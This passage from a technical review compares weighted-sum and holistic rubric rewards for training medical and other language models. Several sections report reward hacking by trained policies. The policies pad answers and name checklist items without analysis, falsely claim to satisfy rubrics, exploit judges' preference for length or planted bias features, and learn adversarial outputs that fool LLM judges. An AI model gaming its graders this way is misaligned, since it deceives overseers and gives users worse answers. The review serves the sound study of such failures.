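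The two methods may also have differed in the number of judge calls. The paper's description suggests that the explicit judge was given one criterion per call, which could explain some of the gap. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge that did much worse with separate calls in the Java exam study by Pathak and colleagues, even though code added up the marks in both designs.

The explicit arm used a single set of hand-assigned weights, most of which probably came from the instructions for writing rubrics. Under those instructions, each item gets a number as well as a label: 5 for Essential, 3 or 4 for Important, 1 or 2 for Optional, and −1 or −2 for a Pitfall. Dividing the middle of each range by 5 gives 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 for the first three labels, exactly the weights in the code. The same rule would give a Pitfall a weight of magnitude 0.3, but the code used 0.8 or 0.9, so Pitfalls counted about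 three times as much as they would have under that rule.

Dawes's results suggest that changing a weight from 0.7 to 0.5 would rarely matter. Getting the direction of an item wrong would matter more. Given the mix of labels in the two datasets, Pitfalls carried roughly 15% to 18% of the total weight. If some of them kept their negative wording while the code gave them positive weights, the formula could have rewarded omissions that an implicit judge would have recognized as faults. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, but checking a few hundred verdicts would show whether it did.

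One part of the HealthBench result clearly favors implicit aggregation. In HealthBench, a judge rules on each of the physicians' criteria separately, and code computes a weighted score. RaR-Explicit was trained on a reward of almost the same form, which should have given it an advantage, but it still scored lower than RaR-Implicit. The advantage may have been small, though, because a language model wrote the training rubrics and physicians wrote the test rubrics, and a policy can get very good at satisfying one set without satisfying the other.

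The formula would have been most likely to do well in a training comparison that used physicians' rubrics, but Gunjal and colleagues trained on such rubrics only with implicit aggregation, in a side experiment with 3,500 HealthBench prompts. The resulting policy scored 34.8% on HealthBench-1k. With rubrics written by a language model, the score was 35.9% when the model had reference answers and 32.0% when it didn't. Reference-Likert scored 31.7%. The weakest rubric method's lead over Reference-Likert, 0.3 points on 1,000 prompts, is well within the noise, although Gunjal and colleagues say that even this method "significantly surpasses" Reference-Likert.

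The same experiment shows how much the choice of rubric writer can matter even with an implicit judge. When the rubrics were written without reference answers, the trained policies scored between 31.1% with Qwen-32B-Instruct as the writer and 34.2% with GPT-4o. That 3.1-point spread is wider than implicit aggregation's 2.1-point lead with GPT-4o's rubrics in the July comparison.

### Later results on generic rubrics and weights

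Later studies give reasons to doubt that RaR-Explicit is the best a formula can do. They also contradict the paper's finding that generic rubrics fail. In the unofficial figures, RaR-Predefined scored less than half as much as Direct-Likert on HealthBench, which Gunjal and colleagues attribute to generic criteria missing what each prompt requires.

*ARES* (2026), which presents a method for generating rubrics automatically for reinforcement learning, compared similar rewards using one dataset and one GRPO setup. Training with question-specific rubrics gave an average score of 52.69 across its tests, slightly more than the 51.79 with a generic rubric. Training with a judge that had no rubric gave 49.53.

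The problem with RaR-Predefined may therefore have been its scoring more than its generic content. Four equally weighted yes-or-no items allow only five reward values, and if most responses to a prompt pass the same number of items, GRPO gets little training signal. *ARES* describes its result as a win for structured rubrics over holistic judgment, but its holistic judge had no rubric. Like the 31% figure, this result isn't evidence about explicit versus implicit aggregation.

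*From Structure to Validity* (2026) suggests that tuning RaR-Explicit's weights alone would not have helped much, unless the Pitfalls were in fact scored in the wrong direction. It tested weights in evaluation, where their effect is easier to isolate, by keeping the criteria and item verdicts fixed and changing only how code combined them. The basic version used importance scores from 1 to 5 that the rubric writer had assigned. Neither a different weighting scheme nor a hierarchy of criteria consistently improved the results, which fits the human research.

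Learning the weights would also require a trusted target. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* describes a 609-parameter network that takes all the criterion scores for a prompt's responses and adjusts the weights, which start out equal. The experiment takes the correct ranking from the dataset's official total scores. Open-ended medical questions rarely come with such a total, and if they did, a team could train on it directly.

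Changing how training uses the item verdicts seems to help more. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) groups criteria into broad classes and optimizes one class at a time, so it needs no fixed formula to combine them. On HealthBench, this method beat fixed weighted sums for models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

They partly explain the gain by showing that adding up rewards reduces their variance. For example, if five classes have equally variable and uncorrelated scores, the average has a fifth of the variance of any one class. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel a uniform reduction, so this explanation works better for training methods without that step. The result still shows that a plain weighted sum is not the strongest way to use item verdicts, at least on this benchmark.

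*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps the separate verdicts but changes the formula that combines them. The judge evaluates each criterion in a separate call, giving a yes-or-no verdict and a short justification, and code totals the positive and negative items separately. The design is meant to give different rewards to responses that differ in quality, and to account for the number of criteria, since prompts with longer rubrics tend to be harder to evaluate.

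### A newer comparison with the opposite order

The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes the most informative later run. A team at the South Korean internet company NAVER was building a medical model from Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model with 31 billion parameters, and tried both methods at the same stage of training. The model being trained had already learned from example consultations, and it reasoned before answering. Another model, Kimi-K3, wrote the rubrics from the conversations without reference answers, and Gemma-4-31B-IT acted as the judge.

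After 200 steps, the team tested both policies on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 of the benchmark's more difficult conversations, and on HealthBench Professional, a separate set of 525 conversations written by physicians. GPT-5-mini graded the answers item by item. The table also gives scores with a length penalty, which HealthBench Professional introduced because longer answers tend to meet more criteria.

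| Measure | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 56.19 | 50.50 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.82 | 31.94 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.30 | 64.07 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.57 | 53.45 |
| Positive criteria met in training | 89.6% | 72.9% |

Without the length penalty, explicit aggregation won both tests, the reverse of RaR's result on HealthBench. One would expect this from an item-by-item test. But the explicit policy's answers had grown to about twice the length of the implicit policy's, and with the penalty, implicit aggregation won both tests.

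The reversal doesn't depend much on the size of the penalty. If the penalty were a third as large, implicit aggregation would still be slightly ahead on HealthBench Professional and well ahead on HealthBench Hard. A reader who doesn't mind long answers could prefer the explicit policy, since it covered more of what the physicians asked for.

The NAVER team suggests that the implicit reward stops rising once meeting further criteria no longer changes the judge's overall impression, while a weighted sum increases with each one. Suppose a response meets 13 of 15 equally weighted criteria, and the judge gives it a 9. Meeting a fourteenth raises the explicit reward by 0.067, but it raises the implicit reward only if the judge moves to a 10. A judge might also mark an answer down for being long or unfocused even if no criterion mentions length.

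A simpler explanation may be that the explicit policy was further along, since it met many more of the training criteria. If it reached 73% coverage earlier in the run with answers as short as the implicit policy's, the two rewards would differ in how fast they change the policy, not in what it learns. Comparing the policies at equal coverage, instead of at the same step, would test this.

Several differences could explain why RaR's unadjusted scores went the other way. RaR's limit of 3,584 tokens left less room for answers to grow. Its policy started out much weaker and probably had basic faults to fix before extra coverage became the easiest way to earn reward. Its judge was also weaker, so the verdicts that the formula added up were probably less accurate. These are guesses, since no experiment varied these factors one at a time.

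The report also warns that the team trained most configurations only once. The length difference is too large to dismiss easily, but leads of four to six points in single runs are less reliable. The team cites *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* for a similar pattern in medical and dialogue tasks, which makes the finding more credible.

The team chose implicit aggregation for this stage of training, then returned to a weighted sum in the next and final stage. There, a model writes a new rubric for each query by comparing the policy's current answers with reference answers from four other models. The judge sees those reference answers when it rules on each criterion. In a version of the model that answers without reasoning first, this stage added 3.07 points on HealthBench Hard and 1.54 on HealthBench Professional, both without the length adjustment. The rubrics, references and formula all changed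 at once, so the gain can't be credited to explicit aggregation.

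## When easy criteria make up for a missed critical one

NAVER's explicit policy met more criteria than its implicit one and wrote answers about twice as long. Extra material is harmless if the reader can use it, but it does harm when it earns back the points a response lost by getting the main decision wrong, because training then does little to correct that decision.

A weighted sum lets other criteria make up for any missed criterion that doesn't outweigh all the others combined. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a medical training prompt in which a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and asks what the cause could be. The rubric has 32 criteria, with weights that add up to 233. Listing the urgent warning signs is worth 10, and stating that the pain came after a car accident is worth 8. An answer that omits the warning signs can recover 8 of the 10 lost points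 by repeating what the patient just said about the accident.

### What a policy learns from a fixed rate

Let p_j be the probability that the policy's response meets criterion j. If all the weights are positive, the expected reward is

E[r] = Σ w_j p_j / Σ w_j

so a small increase in p_j raises the expected reward by w_j / Σ w_j times that increase. This rate is the same whether the criterion requires a difficult clinical decision or a stock phrase. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care, with a reminder to stay hydrated. With equal weights the two earn the same, but the model can already produce the reminder, while it often gets the triage wrong.

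Suppose a rubric has 30 criteria of equal weight, and the policy triages correctly 40% of the time and mentions fluids 20% of the time. Learning to mention fluids in every answer adds 0.8/30 = 0.027 to the expected reward. Raising correct triage from 40% to 50% adds 0.0033, an eighth as much, and probably takes more training. GRPO makes the imbalance worse because it can reinforce only behavior that already appears in some of the sampled responses, and the right decision on a hard case may not appear in any of them, whereas a reminder about fluids will appear in many groups by chance.

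The study presents this as an argument about the objective, not a proof of what training will do. A policy could learn the reminder first and the triage later, in which case compensation would be a temporary problem. Only experiments can show whether that happens.

### The same criteria, combined in two ways

For the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical prompts from RubricHub, a public collection of rubrics. One set of runs used a weighted sum and another used a holistic score, with identically worded criteria. Both judges read the whole checklist in one call, so although their score scales differed, this comparison isolates the effect of how criteria are combined better than RaR did.

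The study measures each policy in two ways on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, the kind of checklist the policies trained on. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. They measure whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. Each trained policy's results are averaged over three runs.

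| Policy | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Trained on a holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. A team that reported only the usual HealthBench score would have seen an improvement. In one test case, a user writes only "My baby has a fever." The policy trained on the weighted sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which is that an emergency referral must not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

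The holistic score recovered 38% of the lost appropriateness. The difference was wider with the larger Qwen3-8B, where appropriateness was 47.6 with the holistic score and 29.5 with the sum, compared with 62.5 for the untrained model. At 4B, the holistic policy also had slightly higher coverage, so slower progress in training can't explain why its answers were more appropriate. In the NAVER result, by contrast, the explicit policy may have been further along in training.

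Several other changes did not fix the problem. Halving the response limit made the summed policy's answers 42% shorter but only moved appropriateness to 27.1. Tripling the weights of critical criteria and removing the weight from formatting and duplicate ones gave an appropriateness of 25.3. In a rubric of 30 items that started with equal weights, a tripled item would hold only about 9% of the total weight, and meeting three ordinary items would still make up for missing it.

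A KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the untrained model, restored appropriateness to 49.3, but only at a strength that left coverage at 28.4. The training data doesn't seem to have caused the drop, because fine-tuning the same model on good sample answers from RubricHub, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3, well above the untrained model's score.

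One comparison arm helps separate the effect of compensation from the other changes a holistic judge introduces. It sorts the same criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. The judge still returns yes-or-no verdicts and code still adds them up, but appropriateness rose to 34.9. This is more direct evidence against the plain sum than the holistic result, because a judge that gives an overall score can also react to things outside the rubric. In a related arm with rewritten groups, allowing partial credit made no real difference (36.3 against 36.8). This makes partial credit a slightly less plausible explanation for implicit aggregation's lead in RaR, though nobody tested it on single criteria.

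All-or-nothing rules don't always help. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, study rubrics in which one criterion should count only if another holds, such as credit for using evidence when the facts are wrong. When they removed the credit entirely in such cases, a Qwen2.5-7B policy scored 54.6 on a HealthBench subset, lower than the 56.7 it got with a flat sum. A softer rule scored 62.9. For a criterion with one prerequisite, that rule replaces the judge's probability p with

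p × [q + (1 − q)λ]

where q is the probability that the prerequisite holds and λ is the share of credit that survives if it doesn't. Suppose a judge is 90% sure that the bicarbonate calculation is clear but only 10% sure that the dose is safe. With λ = 0.2, the credit for the calculation falls from 0.9 to 0.25.

Lv and colleagues argue that hard rules are brittle when the judge's verdicts are noisy, which agrees with the older result by Dawes and Gold. But these scores come from rubric benchmarks and measure something closer to coverage than to appropriateness. A hard rule could lower coverage while raising appropriateness.

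### Smaller gains outside medicine

For dialogue, science and writing, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures appropriateness differently, using four general criteria. The answer must address the main request first, fit the user's situation, leave out padding and repetition, and distinguish supported claims from uncertain ones. The dialogue and science figures average three runs, but the writing row compares single runs because its holistic arm was run only once.

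| Domain | Untrained | Weighted sum | Holistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 45.6 | 38.5 | 43.8 |
| Science | 52.2 | 41.0 | 42.8 |
| Writing | 38.9 | 58.4 | 66.0 |

The holistic score recovered most of the loss in dialogue but little of it in science. In writing, both rewards improved on the untrained model by a wide margin, so there was no loss to recover. The harm from compensation therefore varies by domain. One writing run is not enough to estimate the size of the holistic advantage there.

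The wording of the criteria probably explains part of this pattern. Many medical criteria require the answer to mention something, which a policy can do with a phrase. Science criteria more often require a derivation, such as finding a threshold energy from a conserved quantity, and just naming the quantity gets no credit. The science policy's appropriateness still fell, apparently because it added correct but unrequested material. Science rubrics are also shorter, with about 7.5 criteria per question compared with 27 to 32 in the other domains, and four domains are too few to separate the effect of rubric length from that of subject matter.

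### Editing answers before training

The researchers also tested for the incentive directly. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited each one in a specific way and measured how the reward changed. These changes show what each reward would favor at the start of training. The figures are scaled so that the full reward is 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Holistic score |
|---|---|---|
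| Name a checklist item without analyzing it | +7.3 | +1.4 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | −1.7 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 | +0.9 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −4.5 |
| Drop the key advice | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Naming an item raised the weighted sum far more than any other edit in the table. It raised the holistic score only about as much as paraphrasing did, so the name itself added almost nothing there. The needless test had no clear effect on the sum because no criterion forbids it. The holistic judge lowered its score for the needless test by nearly half a step on its ten-point scale, on average, which shows how responding to things outside the rubric can be useful.

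Deleting the critical recommendation lowered the score by about one point under either method, roughly as much as a paraphrase raised it. One reason to prefer an overall score is that it lets a judge fail an answer for missing a critical decision, whatever else the answer contains, but this judge didn't do that. It may have missed the deletion, or the rest of the answer may have implied the advice strongly enough to keep the score up. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

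GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the relative sizes of the edits' effects matter more than the raw numbers. If the effects add, an answer that drops the key advice and names an extra item gains 6.4 points under the sum and 0.2 under the holistic score. The holistic judge removes most of the credit for the extra item, but it doesn't penalize the omission more heavily. That fits the training result, in which the policy trained on holistic scores lost less appropriateness than the one trained on summed scores but still lost a lot.

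### What the holistic policy still got wrong

The holistic policy still scored 36.7, 17.4 points below the untrained model, and its answers were more than three times as long. They were only 9% shorter than the summed policy's, a much smaller gap than in NAVER's comparison. So a holistic reward doesn't reliably keep answers short, even where it makes them more appropriate.

However, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the untrained model's high appropriateness to conservative answers that leave most of the coverage criteria unmet. Someone who wants a complete answer might prefer the holistic policy, despite its lower appropriateness.

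Language models assigned all these scores. On HealthBench's own test of graders, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which graded the main results, scored 0.62 on a measure of agreement with physicians, while the average physician scored 0.65. The gap was wider on criteria about response complexity (0.45 against 0.57), which are especially relevant to answers of 10,000 characters.

Other judges' scores differed in the same direction, but by different amounts. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the untrained, summed and holistic policies 33.7, 14.4 and 21.6 for appropriateness. Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge, gave them 78.0, 69.8 and 77.8. A team that tested only with Doubao-lite would have concluded that the holistic score had solved the problem, because the holistic policy scored almost as high as the untrained one.

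DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna also compared answers in pairs without seeing a rubric. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model's answers to the summed policy's, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of the pairs it decided consistently and GPT-5.6 Luna in 94%, so the fall in appropriateness is not just a result of using a particular list of physician criteria. The study didn't report the same test for the holistic policy.

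### Whether the rubric is at fault instead

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had already observed in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that rubric-trained policies can perform worse than the models they started from. They attribute this to rubrics leaving out too many ways for an answer to go wrong. A rubric can list facts to include, but not every way an answer might be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

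In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a weighted sum of item verdicts, with GPT-OSS-120B as the stronger of two training judges. Three frontier models then compared the trained medical policy with the original model. When given the rubric, these models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

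The rubrics mostly rewarded the policy for including more. In a sample of 500 prompts, criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to meeting 42.5%, while the share it met of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

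This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, and they trained each configuration only once. They didn't test whether adding negative criteria or changing the weights would solve the problem. The judges without a rubric weren't entirely neutral, because they were instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. I expect this favored the original model somewhat, but the fall in factual correctness would be a problem in any case.

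*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes this diagnosis because altering only the aggregation changed the result in medicine and dialogue. But one of its experiments supports both explanations. That experiment added a single criterion to every checklist, which asked the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The table gives medical appropriateness at 4B.

| Reward | Original rubric | One criterion added |
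|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Holistic score | 36.7 | 44.1 |

The new criterion added 8.2 points to the weighted sum, and changing the aggregation added 10.7. Together they added 18.1, slightly less than the 18.9 total of the separate gains. If both changes had fixed the same fault, the second would have added much less after the first. The missing criterion and the weighted sum seem to be separate faults, and fixing one doesn't remove the need to fix the other.

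The added criterion has an unfair advantage as a test of the rubric, because it requires nearly the same thing as the physician criteria used to measure success. It also carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight under the sum, depending on the prompt. It worked mainly by discouraging long answers. On the untrained model's answers, the training judge marked it unmet 54.0% of the time. Adding rubric terms raised this to 81.7%, but deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked a sample of the unmet verdicts on the original answers and rated 52.0% of them unwarranted. Apparently, a crude criterion that a judge often applies wrongly can still improve the policy if it encourages useful changes.

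The editing experiment also makes the two diagnoses harder to separate. When a holistic judge penalizes a needless test, it applies a criterion the rubric lacks, so part of what looks like better aggregation may come from filling gaps in the rubric. The grouped arm is less ambiguous in this way and still recovered 8.9 points, so missing criteria can't be the whole explanation.

Adding penalties to a rubric helps only if they name the right faults. The rubrics in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* already gave negative weights to errors a reply might make, but that didn't keep the explicit policy's answers short. Two other approaches don't require a holistic score. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defective rubrics before training begins. It presents this as a complement to methods that act during training, such as *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which removes a random subset of criteria at every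 step so that the policy never trains on exactly the same rubric twice.

### Fooling the judge one item at a time

Even when the judge scores every criterion correctly, the total can favor the worse answer, because points from easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one. A policy can also learn to get credit for criteria it hasn't met, and itemized scoring is clearly vulnerable to this.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often the training judge gave credit wrongly. They looked at criteria for which the policy had gained credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and counted a credit as wrong if all three frontier judges rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise over time. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge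 in RaR, so RaR's explicit policy may have learned from similar errors. But RaR's implicit policy had the same judge, and nobody measured how often that judge's overall scores were wrong.

The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. In 36.0% of cases, the judge passed a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them. In 34.6%, it treated something unstated as stated. In 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. The mix was nearly the same for both training judges, although the weaker one made about seven times as many errors. Clearer criteria would help with the first group, as they did in the bicarbonate example, but less with the others.

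A policy can also pass by claiming that its response satisfies the rubric. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), which studies ways to prepare a model before rubric training, a policy increasingly made this claim even when its responses lacked the derivation or explanation the rubric required. When a model regraded 4,096 responses from step 600 with a prompt designed to catch this shortcut, their average rubric score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Part of the drop could come from stricter grading in general, but that alone probably doesn't explain a fall of about half.

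The repair uses the itemized format by requiring the second judge to quote supporting text for each content criterion, then checking the quotes against the response. A claim such as "this answer includes a full derivation" does not count as the derivation. A similar check would be much harder to build for an overall score, which has no single claim for a quote to support.

### Appealing to the judge's taste

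A holistic judge, by contrast, may reward qualities that the rubric doesn't mention. If the judge likes long, confident or well-formatted answers, the policy can improve its score without meeting any more of the criteria. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. Much of its discussion concerns reward models trained on human preferences, which, like a holistic judge, reduce a whole answer to one number.

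*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used preferences from a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, to train smaller judges, then trained policies against those. Training against judges that didn't reason before answering easily led to reward hacking. Policies trained against reasoning judges did well according to GPT-OSS-120B, but partly by learning adversarial outputs that also deceived other LLM judges and scored well on Arena-Hard. A second holistic judge may therefore miss the problem.

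How quickly a policy finds a judge's weakness depends on the weakness. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted one by adding a bonus of 0.5 to a response's rubric score if the response had a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing phrase, praise for itself or a fixed format. They recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the policy began to optimize for the bonus at the expense of the task.

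It did so in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset, starting between steps 68 and 478. The policy tended to find a feature sooner if it already appeared more often in good answers. In the health runs, training without a planted bias raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

A bonus of that size is probably much larger than most natural biases, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary judges cause this, but the timing is still informative. Thorough answers tend to be longer than careless ones, so by the same logic a judge's preference for length should be among the first things a policy learns to exploit. The holistic policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* wrote far more than the untrained model, but its rubric also rewarded extra content, and the results can't separate the two causes.

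An overall judgment can also let strengths make up for a missed criterion. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared answers to science questions without a rubric, it preferred the summed policy's answer to the untrained model's in 262 of 300 pairs. But when the same judge checked for padding and repetition, at most 1% of the summed policy's answers passed, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's. It apparently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the padding. GPT-5.6 Luna mostly preferred the untrained model's answers in the same pairs. With a holistic reward, the choice between these two judges could determine whether the policy learns to pad its answers.

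None of these experiments tested both methods with the same biased judge. The setup by Wang and colleagues could be adapted so that one judge with a known preference gives item verdicts in one arm and an overall score in the other. A preference for confident prose might change an overall score more easily than a verdict on whether the answer gives a dose. But if it did change the verdicts, it could change many at once, and the weighted sum would add up all those changes.

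## Consistency across runs, judges and scales

Papers use "consistency" for at least four properties, and a judge can have one without the others. Repeatability means that the same judge gives a response the same score on a second run. A judge that always prefers confident prose can be repeatable and still be biased. Agreement between judges means that a different model would give the same score, and agreement with people means that human graders would. Resolution is the ability to tell close responses apart. A judge that rated every response 7 out of 10 would be perfectly repeatable but have no resolution, and a policy trained on its scores would learn nothing from them.

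Itemized scoring has a real advantage in resolution, at least with long rubrics. Its advantage in the other three is much less clear.

### Repeated runs

When Rao and Callison-Burch reran their joint calls, between 7% and 14% of the verdicts changed. Suppose a rubric has 30 equally weighted yes-or-no items, its total is scaled from 0 to 1, and 12% of the verdicts change between two runs. If the changes are independent and go up as often as down, the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the changes correlate at 0.3, the standard deviation is about 0.20.

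For comparison, one step on a scale from 1 to 10 equals 0.11 after the code rescales it to 0–1. A holistic judge would match the figure of 0.06 if its rating moved by one step in about a third of reruns. None of the comparisons described so far includes reruns of both methods on the same responses, so it is unclear whether real judges do better or worse than that.

Such a test would be cheap. A team could take a few hundred GRPO groups, score every response five times with each method, and compute

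reliability = V_between / (V_between + V_rerun)

where V_between is the variance of the responses' true average scores within a group and V_rerun is the variance between runs on one response. The ratio matters more than the noise alone. A holistic judge with twice the noise could still give the better reward if it spread the responses three times as far apart.

Averaging several runs reduces only the errors that change from run to run. In the *Autorubric* paper, Rao and Callison-Burch had the same judge vote three or five times on each criterion in CHARM-100. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose by at most 1.1 points, and GPT-5.4-nano's fell by 2 to 4 points. They ran each setup once, so the small changes may be chance, but the result suggests that these judges mostly make the same mistakes on every run.

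### Why more items help less than they seem to

The same limit applies to adding items. If errors correlate at 0.3, then by the earlier formula for correlated errors, the error variance of the average never falls below 0.3 times that of a single verdict, however long the rubric is. It is 0.32 times with 30 items and 0.31 times with 60, so 30 such items reduce the error variance about as much as three independent ones.

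Averaging many verdicts is still better than relying on one verdict of the same quality. But that doesn't show that a weighted sum is less noisy than a holistic score, because a judge giving an overall rating has read all 30 criteria and may do some averaging itself.

GRPO cancels out errors that affect every response in a group equally, so the harmful errors are those that affect many item scores for one response but not for the others.

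### Agreement with human graders

A judge can also be too strict on every item, and adding items will not average that out. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans, using ten rubric items per research goal. They asked machine learning experts to grade plans for 100 goals, with three experts per goal, and compared the experts' majority verdict on each item with the verdicts of three LLM judges.

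The judges agreed with almost all of the experts' "not met" verdicts but with fewer than half of their "met" verdicts. The last two columns show how many items each grader passed, calculated from the published agreement rates.

| Grader | Agreed with "met" | Agreed with "not met" | Passed, trained model | Passed, initial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert majority | | | 84% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 22–29% | 95–98% | 25% | 18% |
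| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31–34% | 96–98% | 29% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46–49% | 89–91% | 40% | 40% |

Part of the gap comes from the instructions. The judges could pass an item only if the relevant part of the plan followed all seven general guidelines, such as being specific and well justified. The experts generally passed an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. So the figures don't show that the judges were wrong.

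They do show that the level of a score and the comparison between scores are separate matters. GPT-5 passed less than a third as many items as the experts, yet it preserved their preference for the trained model. Gemini came closest to the experts' level and lost the difference between the models entirely. (With about 1,000 items per model, gaps of a few points are uncertain.)

Goel and colleagues also asked the judges which plan was better overall. GPT-5 agreed with the experts' overall preference most often, at 75%, although it had agreed with them least on individual items. Gemini reached 74% and Claude 50%. A team that picked a judge for its agreement on individual items could therefore pick the wrong one for GRPO, which depends on the better plan scoring higher.

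Agreement also depends on how many verdicts the judge can choose from. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared three judges with nine human annotators on reports from web research systems. Each of the benchmark's 2,593 human-written criteria can be judged satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. They measured agreement with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each verdict and averages the results. Agreement was between 0.53 and 0.57 with all three verdicts, and between 0.72 and 0.76 when they counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied".

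Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish between answers. The agreement scores are weak support for this, because agreement is easier with two classes than with three. Random guesses would score about 0.50 with two balanced classes and 0.33 with three.

F1 also counts every mismatch equally, but mismatches can change a reward by different amounts. If a person marks an item as partially satisfied and the judge marks it as satisfied, the reward is off by half the item's weight with three levels. With two levels, where partially satisfied counts as not satisfied, it is off by the full weight. If the judge marks the same item as not satisfied, the error is half the weight with three levels and disappears with two. Merging the levels makes some errors larger and hides others, so a higher F1 doesn't guarantee a better reward.

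The wording of the criteria also affected agreement. Adding short examples to each criterion raised the two-level F1 by 1 to 3 points. Having a language model expand the criteria lowered it by about 20 points, probably because the new wording changed their meaning. Using a model to polish an expert's rubric before training carries the same risk.

### Agreement between judges

Raw agreement can look impressive when most verdicts are the same anyway, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

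κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each judge kept its pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade reports from three research systems on 931 criteria, each in a separate call. The judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts. They would have agreed on about 54% by chance, so κ was 0.53. They disagreed on 28% of the criteria about critical analysis but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth.

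| System | Score from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Score from Gemini 3 Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 | 0.118 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 | 0.151 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 | 0.039 |

Both judges ranked the systems in the same order, which is reassuring for a leaderboard. But Gemini 3 Flash scored OpenAI's system 0.153 above Grok's, while Claude scored it 0.041 above, so Gemini wasn't simply more lenient by a fixed amount. Fixed weights guarantee that both judges' verdicts go into the same formula, but the scores can still differ this much because the verdicts differ.

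In the study by Goel and colleagues, κ between pairs of judges was roughly 0.37 to 0.42 on whether a plan satisfied an item. It was 0.57 to 0.63 on the narrower question of whether the plan handled everything the item required, and below 0.35 on whether its rationale was well justified. Splitting a rubric into items therefore helps judges agree mainly when the items are easy to check.

### Changing the judge changes the policy

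In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) measured how such differences affect training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the RaR prompts and rubrics with each of five judges. All runs used implicit aggregation. The judge saw a list of criteria without weights or labels and returned one rating.

On the English part of HealthBench, the untrained model scored 0.257. The trained policies scored from 0.296 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge to 0.339 with GPT-4o-mini, so the best judge produced about twice the gain of the worst. This 4.3-point spread is larger than two of the three HealthBench gaps between implicit and explicit aggregation in RaR. Most of these studies compare aggregation methods with a single judge, so their results could hold only for that judge.

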